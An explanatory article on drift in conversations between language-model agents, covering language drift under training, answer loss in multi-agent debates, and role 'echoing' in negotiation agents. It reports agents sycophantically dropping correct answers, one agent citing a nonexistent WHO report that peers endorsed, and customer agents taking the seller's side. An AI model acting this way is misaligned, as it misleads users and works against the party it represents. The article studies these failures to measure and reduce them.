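# Why conversations between language model agents drift from their assigned task

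## What drift means when agents talk to each other

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a probable continuation. It becomes an *agent* when a developer gives it a role, a goal and sometimes tools, such as a search function or a booking system, and lets it act or write messages over several steps. Developers increasingly connect agents to each other. One agent may negotiate with another on a customer's behalf, or several may debate a question before voting on the answer. A set of agents that pass work to each other is a *pipeline*, and the point where one agent's output becomes another's input is a *hand-off*.

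Over many messages, agents that talk to each other can move steadily away from their task, the roles their developers assigned, the original meanings of their words, or ordinary language. Researchers call this *drift*. The term covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not work on another.

### How an agent conversation runs

A language model keeps no memory between one request and the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the interface is stateless: the developer's program sends the full history of the conversation every time it wants one more message. (A newer option stores the history on Anthropic's side, but the model still works from that history.)

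The request begins with the *system prompt*, which holds the standing instructions, including the role and the goal. The message history follows, with the model's own earlier messages labelled "assistant" and the other party's labelled "user". A developer can also write an "assistant" message by hand, and the model will continue from it as if it had written the message itself. The whole request has to fit in the *context window*, the text available to the model while it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and gives its maximum size as a million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

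To make two agents talk, a program keeps one such history for each agent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) built conversations of this kind between customers' agents and sellers' agents. Each agent has its own private tools and its own system prompt, which gives it an identity and an objective. In one *turn*, an agent receives its partner's last message, may call the model and the tools several times, and then commits to a reply. The program adds only that reply to the partner's history, normally under the "user" label, and the partner takes its turn. Neither agent has access to the other's instructions or reasoning.

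In an ordinary chat, a person who knows what they want writes about half the messages and will object when they do not get it. When agents talk to each other, a model writes every message after the setup, and each message becomes part of the input for the next. A mistake in the third message is still in the input for the fourth, and nothing marks it as a mistake.

The instructions also make up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. If the system prompt is 300 tokens long and each message is 200, the instructions are 60% of the context after one message and under 4% after forty. Their influence doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion, since models can follow a short instruction through a very long conversation. Still, Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as a context grows, an effect known as "context rot".

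### Drift in context and drift in weights

What a model writes depends on the text in its context and on its *weights*, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and determine which continuation is probable. A change in either can cause drift.

Drift can be a change in the context alone. Suppose two agents are asked to write a notice telling residents that a bridge will close on 3 March. The first agent drafts, "The bridge closes on 3 March for repairs." The second replies, "Clear, but a little cold. Could it open with what the bridge means to people?" The first then writes, "For ninety years our bridge has brought neighbours together, and soon it will take a well-earned rest." The date is gone, and the history now contains a request for warmth and a draft that meets it. The model itself has not changed, so if the developer deletes the history and starts again from the same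 system prompt, the plain notice is as likely as it was the first time.

Drift can also occur in the agents' weights. Suppose two agents play a game in which the first describes a picture and the second has to pick it out from several. Both earn a point for a correct pick, and a training program adjusts both agents' weights after every game. Each game begins with an empty history. In the first week, the first agent describes one picture as "a red cup on a table". Some thousands of games later, it describes the same picture as "red cup cup table". Later still, its message is "cup cup cup", and the second agent picks correctly every time. Starting a new conversation will not restore the English, because the change is in the weights. The developer would have to restore an earlier copy of the weights or train the agents again.

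*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives direct evidence that drift can pass from one agent to another through text alone. In a simulated stock-trading task, recent models mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when their context began with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. The recent models' weights were the same in both conditions.

The two kinds are less separate in practice than in these examples. When a history outgrows the window, many systems replace it with a summary, and some also save notes for later sessions. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that these summaries may drop details. A summary could permanently lose the date from the bridge notice, or a saved note about the warmer tone could affect next week's notices. And if a developer trains a model on transcripts of agent conversations, drift that began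 in the context can end up in the weights.

### Task, role, meaning and language

The bridge notice is an example of *task drift*, in which a later answer serves the original task less well than an earlier one. In *role drift*, an agent stops acting for the party it represents. Meaning can drift even when the task and role stay the same, as when "closes on 3 March" becomes "closes in early March" at one hand-off and "closes in spring" at the next. The language itself can also drift, as in the cups example.

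An agent's messages can be fluent and achieve the task without keeping their ordinary English meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, give the example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". Under no constraint, it might send "floopy globber". If training rewards only good English, it might send "democracy is a political system". With a further constraint on meaning, it might send "a pair of elephants and a large feline". The sentence about democracy would score well on both fluency and the task if the partner had learned what it stands for, so detecting the problem requires comparing the message with its intended meaning.

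Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divide language drift into three types, each with its own test:

- *Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency. The test is how probable a separate language model finds the message.
- *Semantic drift* means that the words no longer fit what they describe. Here the test is how probable the message is to a model that also has the picture.
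- In *pragmatic drift* the message is fluent and true, but the partner draws something from it that a human would not. They know of no general automatic test for this, and use the gap between the agent's success with its usual partner and its success with human listeners.

Each test compares the message with one fixed reference and misses other kinds of drift. Measures of task success have the same limit. A program that counts completed hotel bookings will include one in which the customer's agent has started arguing the hotel's side, a failure that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe. A good score on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others. With trained agents, a rising task score can even be a warning, because training for a higher score may be driving their language away from English.

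### How training can pull language away from English

In *supervised training* a developer supplies examples that people wrote, and the training program adjusts the weights to make those examples more probable. For a picture $u$ with a human caption $c$, whose words are $c_1, c_2$ and so on, the program tries to make this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{supervised}} = -\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, u)$$

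Here $p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, u)$ is the probability the model gives to the next word of the caption, given the picture and the words so far.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no example to copy. The model writes a message $m$ of its own, something outside the model returns a score, the reward $r$, and the program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring messages become more probable. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues the reward is 1 if the listener picks the right picture and −1 if it does not, and the quantity to make small is

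$$L_{\text{reward}} = -r \sum_i \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i}, u)$$

The two formulas are nearly the same, but the words come from people in the first and from the model in the second. In the second, the reward alone determines whether training makes those words more or less likely. Nothing in that formula refers to English, so if "cup cup cup" earns a reward of 1, training makes it more likely.

*Self-play* means that copies of one model interact with each other, either to produce training data or to converse. In older research on agents that learn to communicate, the term also covers a speaker and a listener that learn together. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* that imitating people and maximising reward can conflict. They want a language that agrees with the human examples and lets agents earn a high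 reward.

The second constraint alone rules out very little. In one of their games, each object has six properties with ten possible values apiece, and the speaker has sixty words, one for each value. If the listener learns along with the speaker, any one-to-one pairing of words and values works as well as any other. There are 60! such pairings, or about $8 \times 10^{81}$, and only one is the language the researchers intended. The reward gives agents that start from that language no incentive to keep it. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe the usual outcome in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* as a slow loss of both syntax and meaning once training aims only at completing the task.

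A common brake on this is a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before the reward training began. The training program compares the two as it goes and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the new model's probabilities move away from the old one's. The usual yardstick is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If $q$ gives the new model's probabilities and $p$ the reference model's, it is

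$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose only two messages are possible, "yes" and "no", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the new model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the new model had stayed at 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would be zero. The divergence rises most when the new model favors messages that the reference model almost never produces, which is why the penalty discourages invented codes. For example, if the reference model gives "yes" 0.99 and "floopy" 0.01, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 1.61.

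KL divergence, often called "KL distance", is not a true distance because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping $q$ and $p$ in the first example changes the value from 0.37 to 0.51. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with rewards that reflect people's preferences, describes a KL penalty against a reference model as the most popular safeguard of its type, used in most implementations as of 2026.

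The same measure can track drift outside training. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compute it at each turn of a conversation, between the model under test and a reference model that receives the same history. The reference is GPT-4.1, a different and stronger model, with the user's original goal in its context. Two different models will disagree somewhat even at the first turn, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of drift compared with a change in the gap from turn to turn.

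### Error, exploration and drift

Drift is change in a particular direction over time. An agent that gets a sum wrong in one message and right in the next has made an error but has not drifted. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces the idea, which is older than computing, to the linguist Edward Sapir, who wrote of human languages undergoing a "cumulative shifting in some special direction". Showing drift therefore takes a series of messages and a fixed point to compare them with.

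A drift score depends on the fixed point it is measured from. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study whether trading agents with fixed weights stray from their original goal as the context fills up and competing goals appear in it. They compare the agent with itself in a run without these pressures, not with a perfect trader. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2, because the 20% it misplaced even without pressure does not count.

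Having a direction does not mean going on for ever. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence in their conversations tended to level off.

Exploration is harder to tell apart from drift, because it also begins with a move away from a good answer. Suppose one group's answers score 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 over four rounds of debate, while another's score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The first group looks worse after two rounds but ends with the better answer. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) use the word *recovery* for a debate that returns to its earlier level or exceeds it, and they leave open whether some drift is a natural by-product of trying out ideas. In a live debate nobody has the correct answer to score against, so an observer who stops the agents at the first decline will sometimes stop them before they reach a better answer.

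## Debates in which agents abandon better answers

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. Developers hope that agents with wrong answers will correct them after reading better arguments, but agents with right answers can also abandon them. Becker and colleagues found many debates that ended with a worse answer than they began with, which they call *problem drift*. It is a form of task drift that occurs entirely within the agents' context.

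### How the debates ran

For each question, Llama-3.1-70B (an open model that Meta released in 2024) invented three suitable experts. For a translation question, for example, it mightInvent a professional translator, a native English speaker and a native German speaker. Three copies of the model played these experts for seven rounds ("turns" in the paper). In each round, every agent wrote one message, either agreeing with the current solution or proposing another. The agents then voted, and the winning solution went into the next round. In a second version, the agents worked by consensus, improving a shared draft without voting between rounds. Becker and colleagues also repeated some experiments with Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model.

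The prompt restated the whole task in every round and included an instruction for each agent to "Improve the current solution", whether or not the solution needed improving. Both features matter for interpreting the results.

Three of the ten tasks required free text: a one-sentence news summary (XSum), a paraphrase (ETPC) and a translation (WMT19). Six were multiple-choice tests of reasoning or knowledge. The last, IFEval, tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions. Each task had between 226 and 541 examples, drawn at random three times. Answers to the multiple-choice tasks and IFEval score 1 or 0. Free-text answers are scored with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how close an answer is to a human-written reference.

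### Measuring drift with FOCUS

The measure of drift is the change in score from one round to the next:

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = P(\hat{y}^{(r)}, y) - P(\hat{y}^{(r-1)}, y)$$

Here $\hat{y}^{(r)}$ is the group's solution after round $r$, $y$ is the reference answer and $P$ is the task's score. A debate has drifted if these changes add up to a negative number, and the size of that number is the strength of the drift.

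Suppose a debate scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 over five rounds. From the second round on, FOCUS is 0, −1, 0 and 1. The sum after four rounds is −1, so the debate has drifted with strength 1. After five rounds the sum is 0, and the debate counts as recovered.

Each score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

$$\sum_{r=2}^{N} \text{FOCUS}_r = P(\hat{y}^{(N)}, y) - P(\hat{y}^{(1)}, y)$$

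The sum is the last score minus the first, so a debate that scores 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gets the same total as one that was right throughout. On a multiple-choice question, drift of strength 1 means only that the group was right at first and is wrong now. Becker and colleagues define problem drift as a "systematic decay", but a single uncorrected mistake also satisfies the formula. Showing that the decay is systematic requires evidence from many debates.

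### How often debates drift and recover

| Task | Type | Debates that drift (%) | Drifting debates that recover (%) | Rounds with a falling score, per debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETPC | free text | 88.6 | 19.8 | 2.23 |
| WMT19 | free text | 76.3 | 8.5 | 1.42 |
| XSum | free text | 74.6 | 19.0 | 1.29 |
| IFEval | instructions | 20.8 | 44.7 | 0.25 |
| ETHICS | knowledge | 15.5 | 45.4 | 0.18 |
| WinoGrande | reasoning | 14.9 | 39.4 | 0.17 |
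| GPQA | knowledge | 13.3 | 23.3 | 0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 13.1 | 25.9 | 0.14 |
| AQUA-RAT | reasoning | 8.4 | 39.1 | 0.09 |
| StrategyQA | reasoning | 6.6 | 18.5 | 0.07 |

In the abstract of the version published in March 2026, Becker and colleagues report drift of 76–89% on free-text tasks, a range that excludes the 74.6% for XSum.

The free-text figures are probably too high, because BERTScore changes whenever the wording changes, and any fall, however small, counts as drift. In one transcript, the agents had to translate a German sentence whose reference translation is "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." They first chose "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending", and a round later "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". A bilingual reader might find the second version only slightly worse, but the score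 fell from 56.59 to 0 on BLEU, another common measure, which counts runs of words shared with the reference. The low recovery rate in translation may have the same cause, because agents who keep rewording a sentence are unlikely to return to the reference's exact phrasing.

The multiple-choice results are more reliable, because a change in wording alone can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Across 5,486 debates on those six tasks, 411 ended with a worse answer than they had after the first round and 286 with a better one. In the rest, about 87%, the answer got neither better nor worse. The net loss is 125 debates, or 2.3 percentage points.

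In these counts, agents lost more right answers than they gained because more debates began with a right answer. Average accuracy was about 65%, so roughly 3,600 debates began with the right answer and 1,900 with a wrong one. On those figures, agents abandoned about 11% of the right answers and corrected about 15% of the wrong ones. The counts therefore don't show that agents give up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

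### Why agents leave a correct answer

To find out what goes wrong, Becker and colleagues had eight people, all doctoral students or research assistants in language processing, read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt held the three messages before the score fell and the three messages of the round in which it fell. An annotator could choose several labels:

| Error type | Excerpts |
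|---|---|
| Lack of progress (repetition, circular discussion) | 60 |
| Low-quality feedback (excessive criticism or agreement) | 45 |
| Lack of clarity (overanalysis, insignificant changes) | 43 |
| Failure to comply with the task | 35 |
| Knowledge gap (including invented facts) | 28 |
| Logical error | 28 |
| Low-quality engagement (ignoring the others) | 25 |
| Linguistic error | 23 |
| None of these | 29 |
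| Other | 8 |

Lack of progress accounts for the 35% in the abstract, but repetition alone cannot lower a score unless the answer also changes. Becker and colleagues observe that once agents agree and have nothing left to add, they tend to propose small changes, some of which do harm. The 29 excerpts under "none of these" (17%) include debates that the annotator did not consider to be drifting. Only one annotator read each excerpt, so there is no way to check how consistently the annotators applied the labels.

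In one transcript, three agents were asked how Mrs Fairfax differs from the narrator in a passage from *Jane Eyre*. All three first chose the correct option, that she is more willing to take people at face value. In the next round, the agent playing a "Reluctant Reader" called that option accurate but thought that "more reserved in her observations" was more nuanced. The "Language Expert", which had just seen no need for a change, then agreed, and the group voted for the wrong option.

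Another question was about fights among Chinese schoolchildren. The group had the right figure, 19%, until one agent cited a figure of 29% from a nonexistent 2015 World Health Organization survey report. The agent playing a WHO data analyst vouched for the report, and a round later all three agents had settled on 29%.

These debates seem to go wrong when an agent changes an answer that was fine, perhaps because it was prompted to improve it, and the others accept the change. If this is right, instructing agents to keep the solution unless they can point to an error should reduce the losses.

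Researchers call the second step *sycophancy*, a term they first used for models that tell users what they want to hear. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's purpose in the debate. It also affects judges, who may endorse an answer because it sounds polished or confident. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment by Wynn and colleagues in which agents moved from correct to incorrect answers under peer pressure, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The paper's own main finding is that identical agents do better when each corrects its own work alone than when they debate without guidance. The 45 cases above are not a measure of sycophancy, because "low-quality feedback" also includes excessive criticism.

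### Whether the agents lose sight of the problem

Forgetting the question as the conversation grows cannot explain why these agents drifted, although a single model can do worse late in a long chat. Each agent saw only the task, the current solution and the messages of one previous round, so its context was about as long in round seven as in round two. The largest drop in score also came early, which is further evidence against forgetting. On MMLU-Pro, the average score fell by 2.32 points in the second round, when agents first reconsidered a solution they had already voted for, and by between 0.27 and 0.98 points in each later round.

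The agents do not seem to wander off the subject either. Becker and colleagues tried a second version of FOCUS that compares the meaning of the messages with that of the task description. It had almost no correlation with the score-based version (0.024, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The comparison of meanings is crude, but the *Jane Eyre* debate fits this result. Every message was about Mrs Fairfax, and the group still abandoned the better answer.

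A supplementary run with gpt-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, gives far worse results. Of 355 debates on MMLU-Pro, 209 ended worse than they began, 106 ended better and 40 were wrong throughout. These groups account for all 355 debates, so every debate that started with the right answer must have ended with a wrong one. A fault in the scoring, or in the step that extracts the final answer, seems more likely to me than agents abandoning the right answer every time.

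### Detecting drift and repairing it

FOCUS needs a reference answer, so Becker and colleagues built *DRIFTJudge* to detect drift in live debates. A separate model reads the question and the solutions from two consecutive rounds, then picks the better solution. If it picks the earlier one, DRIFTJudge treats the debate as drifting.

In the published results for MMLU-Pro, DRIFTJudge has a recall of 0.57, meaning that it catches 57% of the rounds that drift. Its specificity is 0.92, so it leaves 92% of the other rounds alone, and its precision is 0.15, so 15% of its alarms are correct. (An earlier version of the paper gave a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.11.) Together these figures determine how rare drift is. If a share $d$ of all rounds drift, then

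$$0.15 = \frac{0.57\,d}{0.57\,d + 0.08\,(1-d)}$$

and $d$ is about 0.024. Out of 1,000 rounds, about 24 drift. The judge catches 14 of them, misses 10 and raises 78 false alarms. It is right about 91% of the time overall, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of the time.

Becker and colleagues tested two responses to an alarm. *Regeneration* discards the round and runs it once more, in case chance produces a better one. *DRIFTPolicy* adds a fourth agent to give the others feedback. The researchers tell this agent in its prompt that the discussion is going badly, and they list the error types from the human study. After a false alarm, the debaters therefore get criticism of a discussion that was going well.

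The published mitigation counts come from tests that used the known answers to detect drift, which avoids false alarms. DRIFTPolicy reduced drift cases from 49.0 to 39.7 (19%), and regeneration reduced them to 35.7 (27%). But the abstract gives DRIFTPolicy's reduction as 31%, which matches the earlier version of the paper, where unrecovered cases fell from 36 to 25 among 373 debates. DRIFTPolicy did better than regeneration in that version but worse in the published table, so the evidence doesn't show which is better.

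The benefit is less clear when DRIFTPolicy relies on DRIFTJudge to detect drift. With Llama and voting, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell over seven rounds from 60.3% to 55.7% without intervention, and from 63.3% to 60.1% with DRIFTPolicy. The debates with DRIFTPolicy finished ahead, but most of that lead was already there after the first round (3 points), before DRIFTPolicy could have had any effect. With Llama and consensus, accuracy fell more with DRIFTPolicy (4.1 points) than without it (2.2). For Qwen2-7B, the fall with voting was 3.7 points without DRIFTPolicy and 0.8 with it, while the fall with consensus was 2.4 points in both cases. Most of these scores varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

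### Whether debate beats a simple vote

Without intervention, accuracy fell between the first round and the seventh in all four of those settings. A developer might do better to collect the agents' first answers, take a vote and skip the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five agents on seven benchmarks. The averages below are for debates in which every agent reads all the others' answers:

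| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting scored highest for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones, as in the experiments of Becker and colleagues. For Qwen, the gap between voting and a short debate comes entirely from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate averaged 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic benchmark is excluded.

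Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. It then hears one peer who is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the agent's probability of being right rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The expected value is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

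More generally, let $A$ be the agent's total weight, $p$ its probability of being right, $n$ the number of answers it hears and $\bar{p}$ the average probability that those answers are right. After the update, its expected probability of being right is

$$\frac{A\,p + n\,\bar{p}}{A + n}$$

which equals $p$ whenever $\bar{p} = p$. A quantity whose expected next value is its current value is a *martingale*. Individual debates can go well or badly, but on average the debate adds nothing. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay roughly flat from round to round.

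Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when its members' average accuracy stays the same. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, and there are only two possible answers, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If debate then brings all five to the same answer without changing how often each is right, the vote is right only 60% of the time, because their answers are no longer independent.

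The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the vote when some agent's response fits the truth closely and the others respond to that. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents read each other's messages.

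Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested which assumption fits by giving agents a peer's reasoning with every mention of the answer removed. They compared correct reasoning with wrong reasoning of the same length. The agents favoured the right answer more after reading correct reasoning, for both models and on both benchmarks, so they were doing more than counting answers. A smaller and older model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no gain from debate, as the martingale predicts.

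In the same work, ordinary debate among four agents beat a vote over 20 independent answers by 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and by 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. The Qwen3-4B margin comes mostly from 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, it shrinks to 0.8 points. Zhao and colleagues warn that their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

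Their most useful contribution may be a formula for the gain from debate:

$$\text{gain} = H R + N I - V L$$

$V$ is the share of questions on which the first vote is right, and $L$ is the fraction of those that the agents get wrong after the debate. $H$ is the share on which the first vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and $R$ is the fraction of those that the agents get right after the debate. $N$ is the share on which no agent has the right answer at first, and $I$ is the fraction of those that the agents get right after the debate.

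Because the agents' first vote is usually right, even a modest tendency to abandon good answers can cancel the gains from debate. Suppose the first vote is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, at least one agent has the right answer on another 150, and no agent has it on the last 150. If debate recovers 40% of the second group and solves 4% of the third, it gains 66 correct answers. If it also changes 5% of the first group to wrong answers, it loses 35, for a net gain of 31. If it changes 10%, it loses 70 and ends up with 4 fewer correct answers than the first vote.

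Some remedies are therefore meant to protect answers that are already right. Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below the 76.9% from voting alone. When they instead used the answer key to keep every correct response unchanged, the average reached 82.9%, so debate could improve considerably if agents were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

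Other remedies change the starting answers or train the agents. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers and started the debate from the five most varied, which made it more likely that at least one was right. They also trained agents to state their confidence and take account of the others'. If confident answers are more often right, the expected probability of a right answer rises with each round, and the martingale no longer holds. Together, the two changes beat voting in every reported comparison, across two models. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can also make an agent's private judgement of a debate favour the correct answer. Only the choice of varied starting answers works without retraining, and on its own it gave mixed results against voting.

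A debate can make the majority vote more accurate even as agents abandon correct answers. In one test, Zhao and colleagues ran four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B on 300 questions. Over five rounds, the majority's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.3%, while the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. By the end, no correct answer was held only by a minority of agents, so further rounds had none to recover. A developer who wanted the lost answers would need to have saved them from the first round.

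## Agents that take on their partner's role

In the debates, agents gave up good answers but kept playing their assigned experts. When agents represent different parties, an agent can also drop its own identity and take on its partner's. For example, a customer's agent might start to talk like the hotel, and the hotel's agent may go along with it. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this form of role drift *echoing*.

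Researchers noticed the problem soon after they began letting chat models talk to each other. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two copies of GPT-3.5, a "user" that gave instructions and an "assistant" that carried them out. Sometimes the assistant began giving instructions and the user followed them. The prompts therefore included the line "Never flip roles!", and the program ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied how often such failures occur when the two agents have different interests.

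### How the echoing study worked

In three of the four tasks, a customer's agent bought a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies from a seller's agent. In the fourth, a patient's agent consulted a doctor's agent. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, counting each reasoning-effort level of a model as a separate version. They paired each version with three sellers (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 66 pairings, and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

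Each agent had private scoring rules. In the hotel task, the customer's agent gained a point for every dollar under $150 a night and lost a point for every dollar over. It also gained 5 points for Wi-Fi and 3 each for breakfast and late checkout. The hotel's agent earned 10 points for completing a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit.

The researchers also varied how firmly the prompt described the role. The shortest version was "You are a customer agent." A second added that the agent should look for the best value, and a third included the warning that it was "not responsible for the hotel's business success". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and parts of it would suit a salesperson, such as the mention of the agent's commission and its "flexibility in pricing and room assignments". The term "customer agent" is also close to "customer service agent". Some of the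 echoing may therefore come from confusing instructions, which remained in the third version.

GPT-4o acted as the judge, reading each completed conversation and deciding whether an agent had taken its partner's role, which agent it was and in which message it first happened. Human reviewers agreed with 91.1% of the judge's verdicts. The paper says this check covered 150 conversations, but its percentages fit a sample of 90 exactly. If the sample was 90, the reviewers confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 conversations that the judge flagged and found it in 2 of the 45 that the judge cleared. These errors nearly cancel out, so correcting for them would change a measured rate of 33% to about 32%.

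The measured rate of echoing depends on which model judges the conversations. On the same sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 41% and GPT-4.1 in 46%. Comparisons between agent models are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

### A hotel booking, message by message

In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted for the customer and GPT-4o for the hotel. The hotel's agent offered to add late checkout to Room 103 for $20, which brought the price to $160 a night, and asked whether the customer would like to proceed.

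The customer's agent could accept, refuse or bargain. It replies, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you." Saving the offer is reasonable because the customer's agent has a tool for that, but "for you" treats the hotel as the guest. The customer's agent then lists what the hotel's agent will "be getting", including a king-sized bed, and asks whether it would like to finalize the booking.

The hotel's agent then confirms the booking at $160, without pointing out that the customer's agent has just offered the hotel one of its own rooms. Neither agent accepts the price. The hotel's agent asks whether to proceed, the customer's agent asks the same question back, and the hotel's agent treats the question as a yes.

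Under the scoring rules, late checkout added 3 points to the customer's score and subtracted 20, so the agent should have refused it. It is less clear that echoing caused the mistake. Shekkizhar and colleagues also print a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 stays in role throughout and the customer pays $175 for a room with breakfast. If the same rules applied to both conversations, the echoing agent scored −2 and the agent that kept its role scored −17.

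In a car sale, echoing even seems to have helped the buyer. The dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The buyer's agent replied, "I can include the backup camera for you", and named a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent called that a great deal, and the buyer saved $1,000.

The examples also differ in how much of the role the agent loses. In another hotel booking, the customer's agent stayed in role until the room was confirmed at $140, then repeated the confirmation and added an odd but harmless line, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In a supply task, a version of OpenAI's o3 that was supposed to buy battery cells wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. The judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so each counts as one case of echoing.

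### Rates by model and task

The table shows the share of conversations with echoing for some of the models that played the customer or patient. A range gives the lowest and highest rates across the three buying tasks, except in the medical column, where it covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro together.

| Model | Buying tasks (%) | Medical consultation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73 | 15–18 |
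| GPT-4o | 17–58 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 on average | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1 on average | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10 | 2 |

Averaged over the buying tasks, the models' echoing rates range from about 5% to 70%. The rates also depend on the task. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by about 43 percentage points between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the lower rates as a customer and the highest as a patient. Small differences in the table mean little. If the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each version of the customer's agent had about 30 per task, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by 18 points in either direction.

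Most models never echoed in the medical consultations. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles distinct. They also warn that echoing is harder to recognize there, because a patient and a doctor working through a problem together may sound alike. It is unmistakable in the case they print, however, where the patient's agent interprets its own test results and tells the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like".

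More reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models took on their partner's role in 37.7% of conversations without reasoning and 32.8% with it. The rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%). Stronger role descriptions did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash still switched roles in 64% to 73% of conversations across all three versions of the prompt, while the OpenAI models gave mixed results.

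Two newer benchmarks for AI salespeople, *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) and *SmartSalesBench* (2026), also report a "role inversion rate" for simulated customers who slip into the seller's role. They count turns, while Shekkizhar and colleagues count conversations, and the two rates can differ greatly. If a simulated customer slipped in 5% of its turns, each turn independent of the others, about a third of conversations with eight customer turns would contain a slip. *SmartSalesBench* also counts customers who give in without a reason in the story, so its rate covers more than echoing.

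### Late slips in completed deals

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that longer conversations make echoing more likely, perhaps because the instructions lose influence. But their conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it typically began near the end, when the agents were closing the deal. That stage is also full of phrases that a customer's agent could copy, such as "your booking is confirmed". This makes it hard to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of closing the deal. One way to test them separately would be to make agents bargain for twenty turns before allowing them to close.

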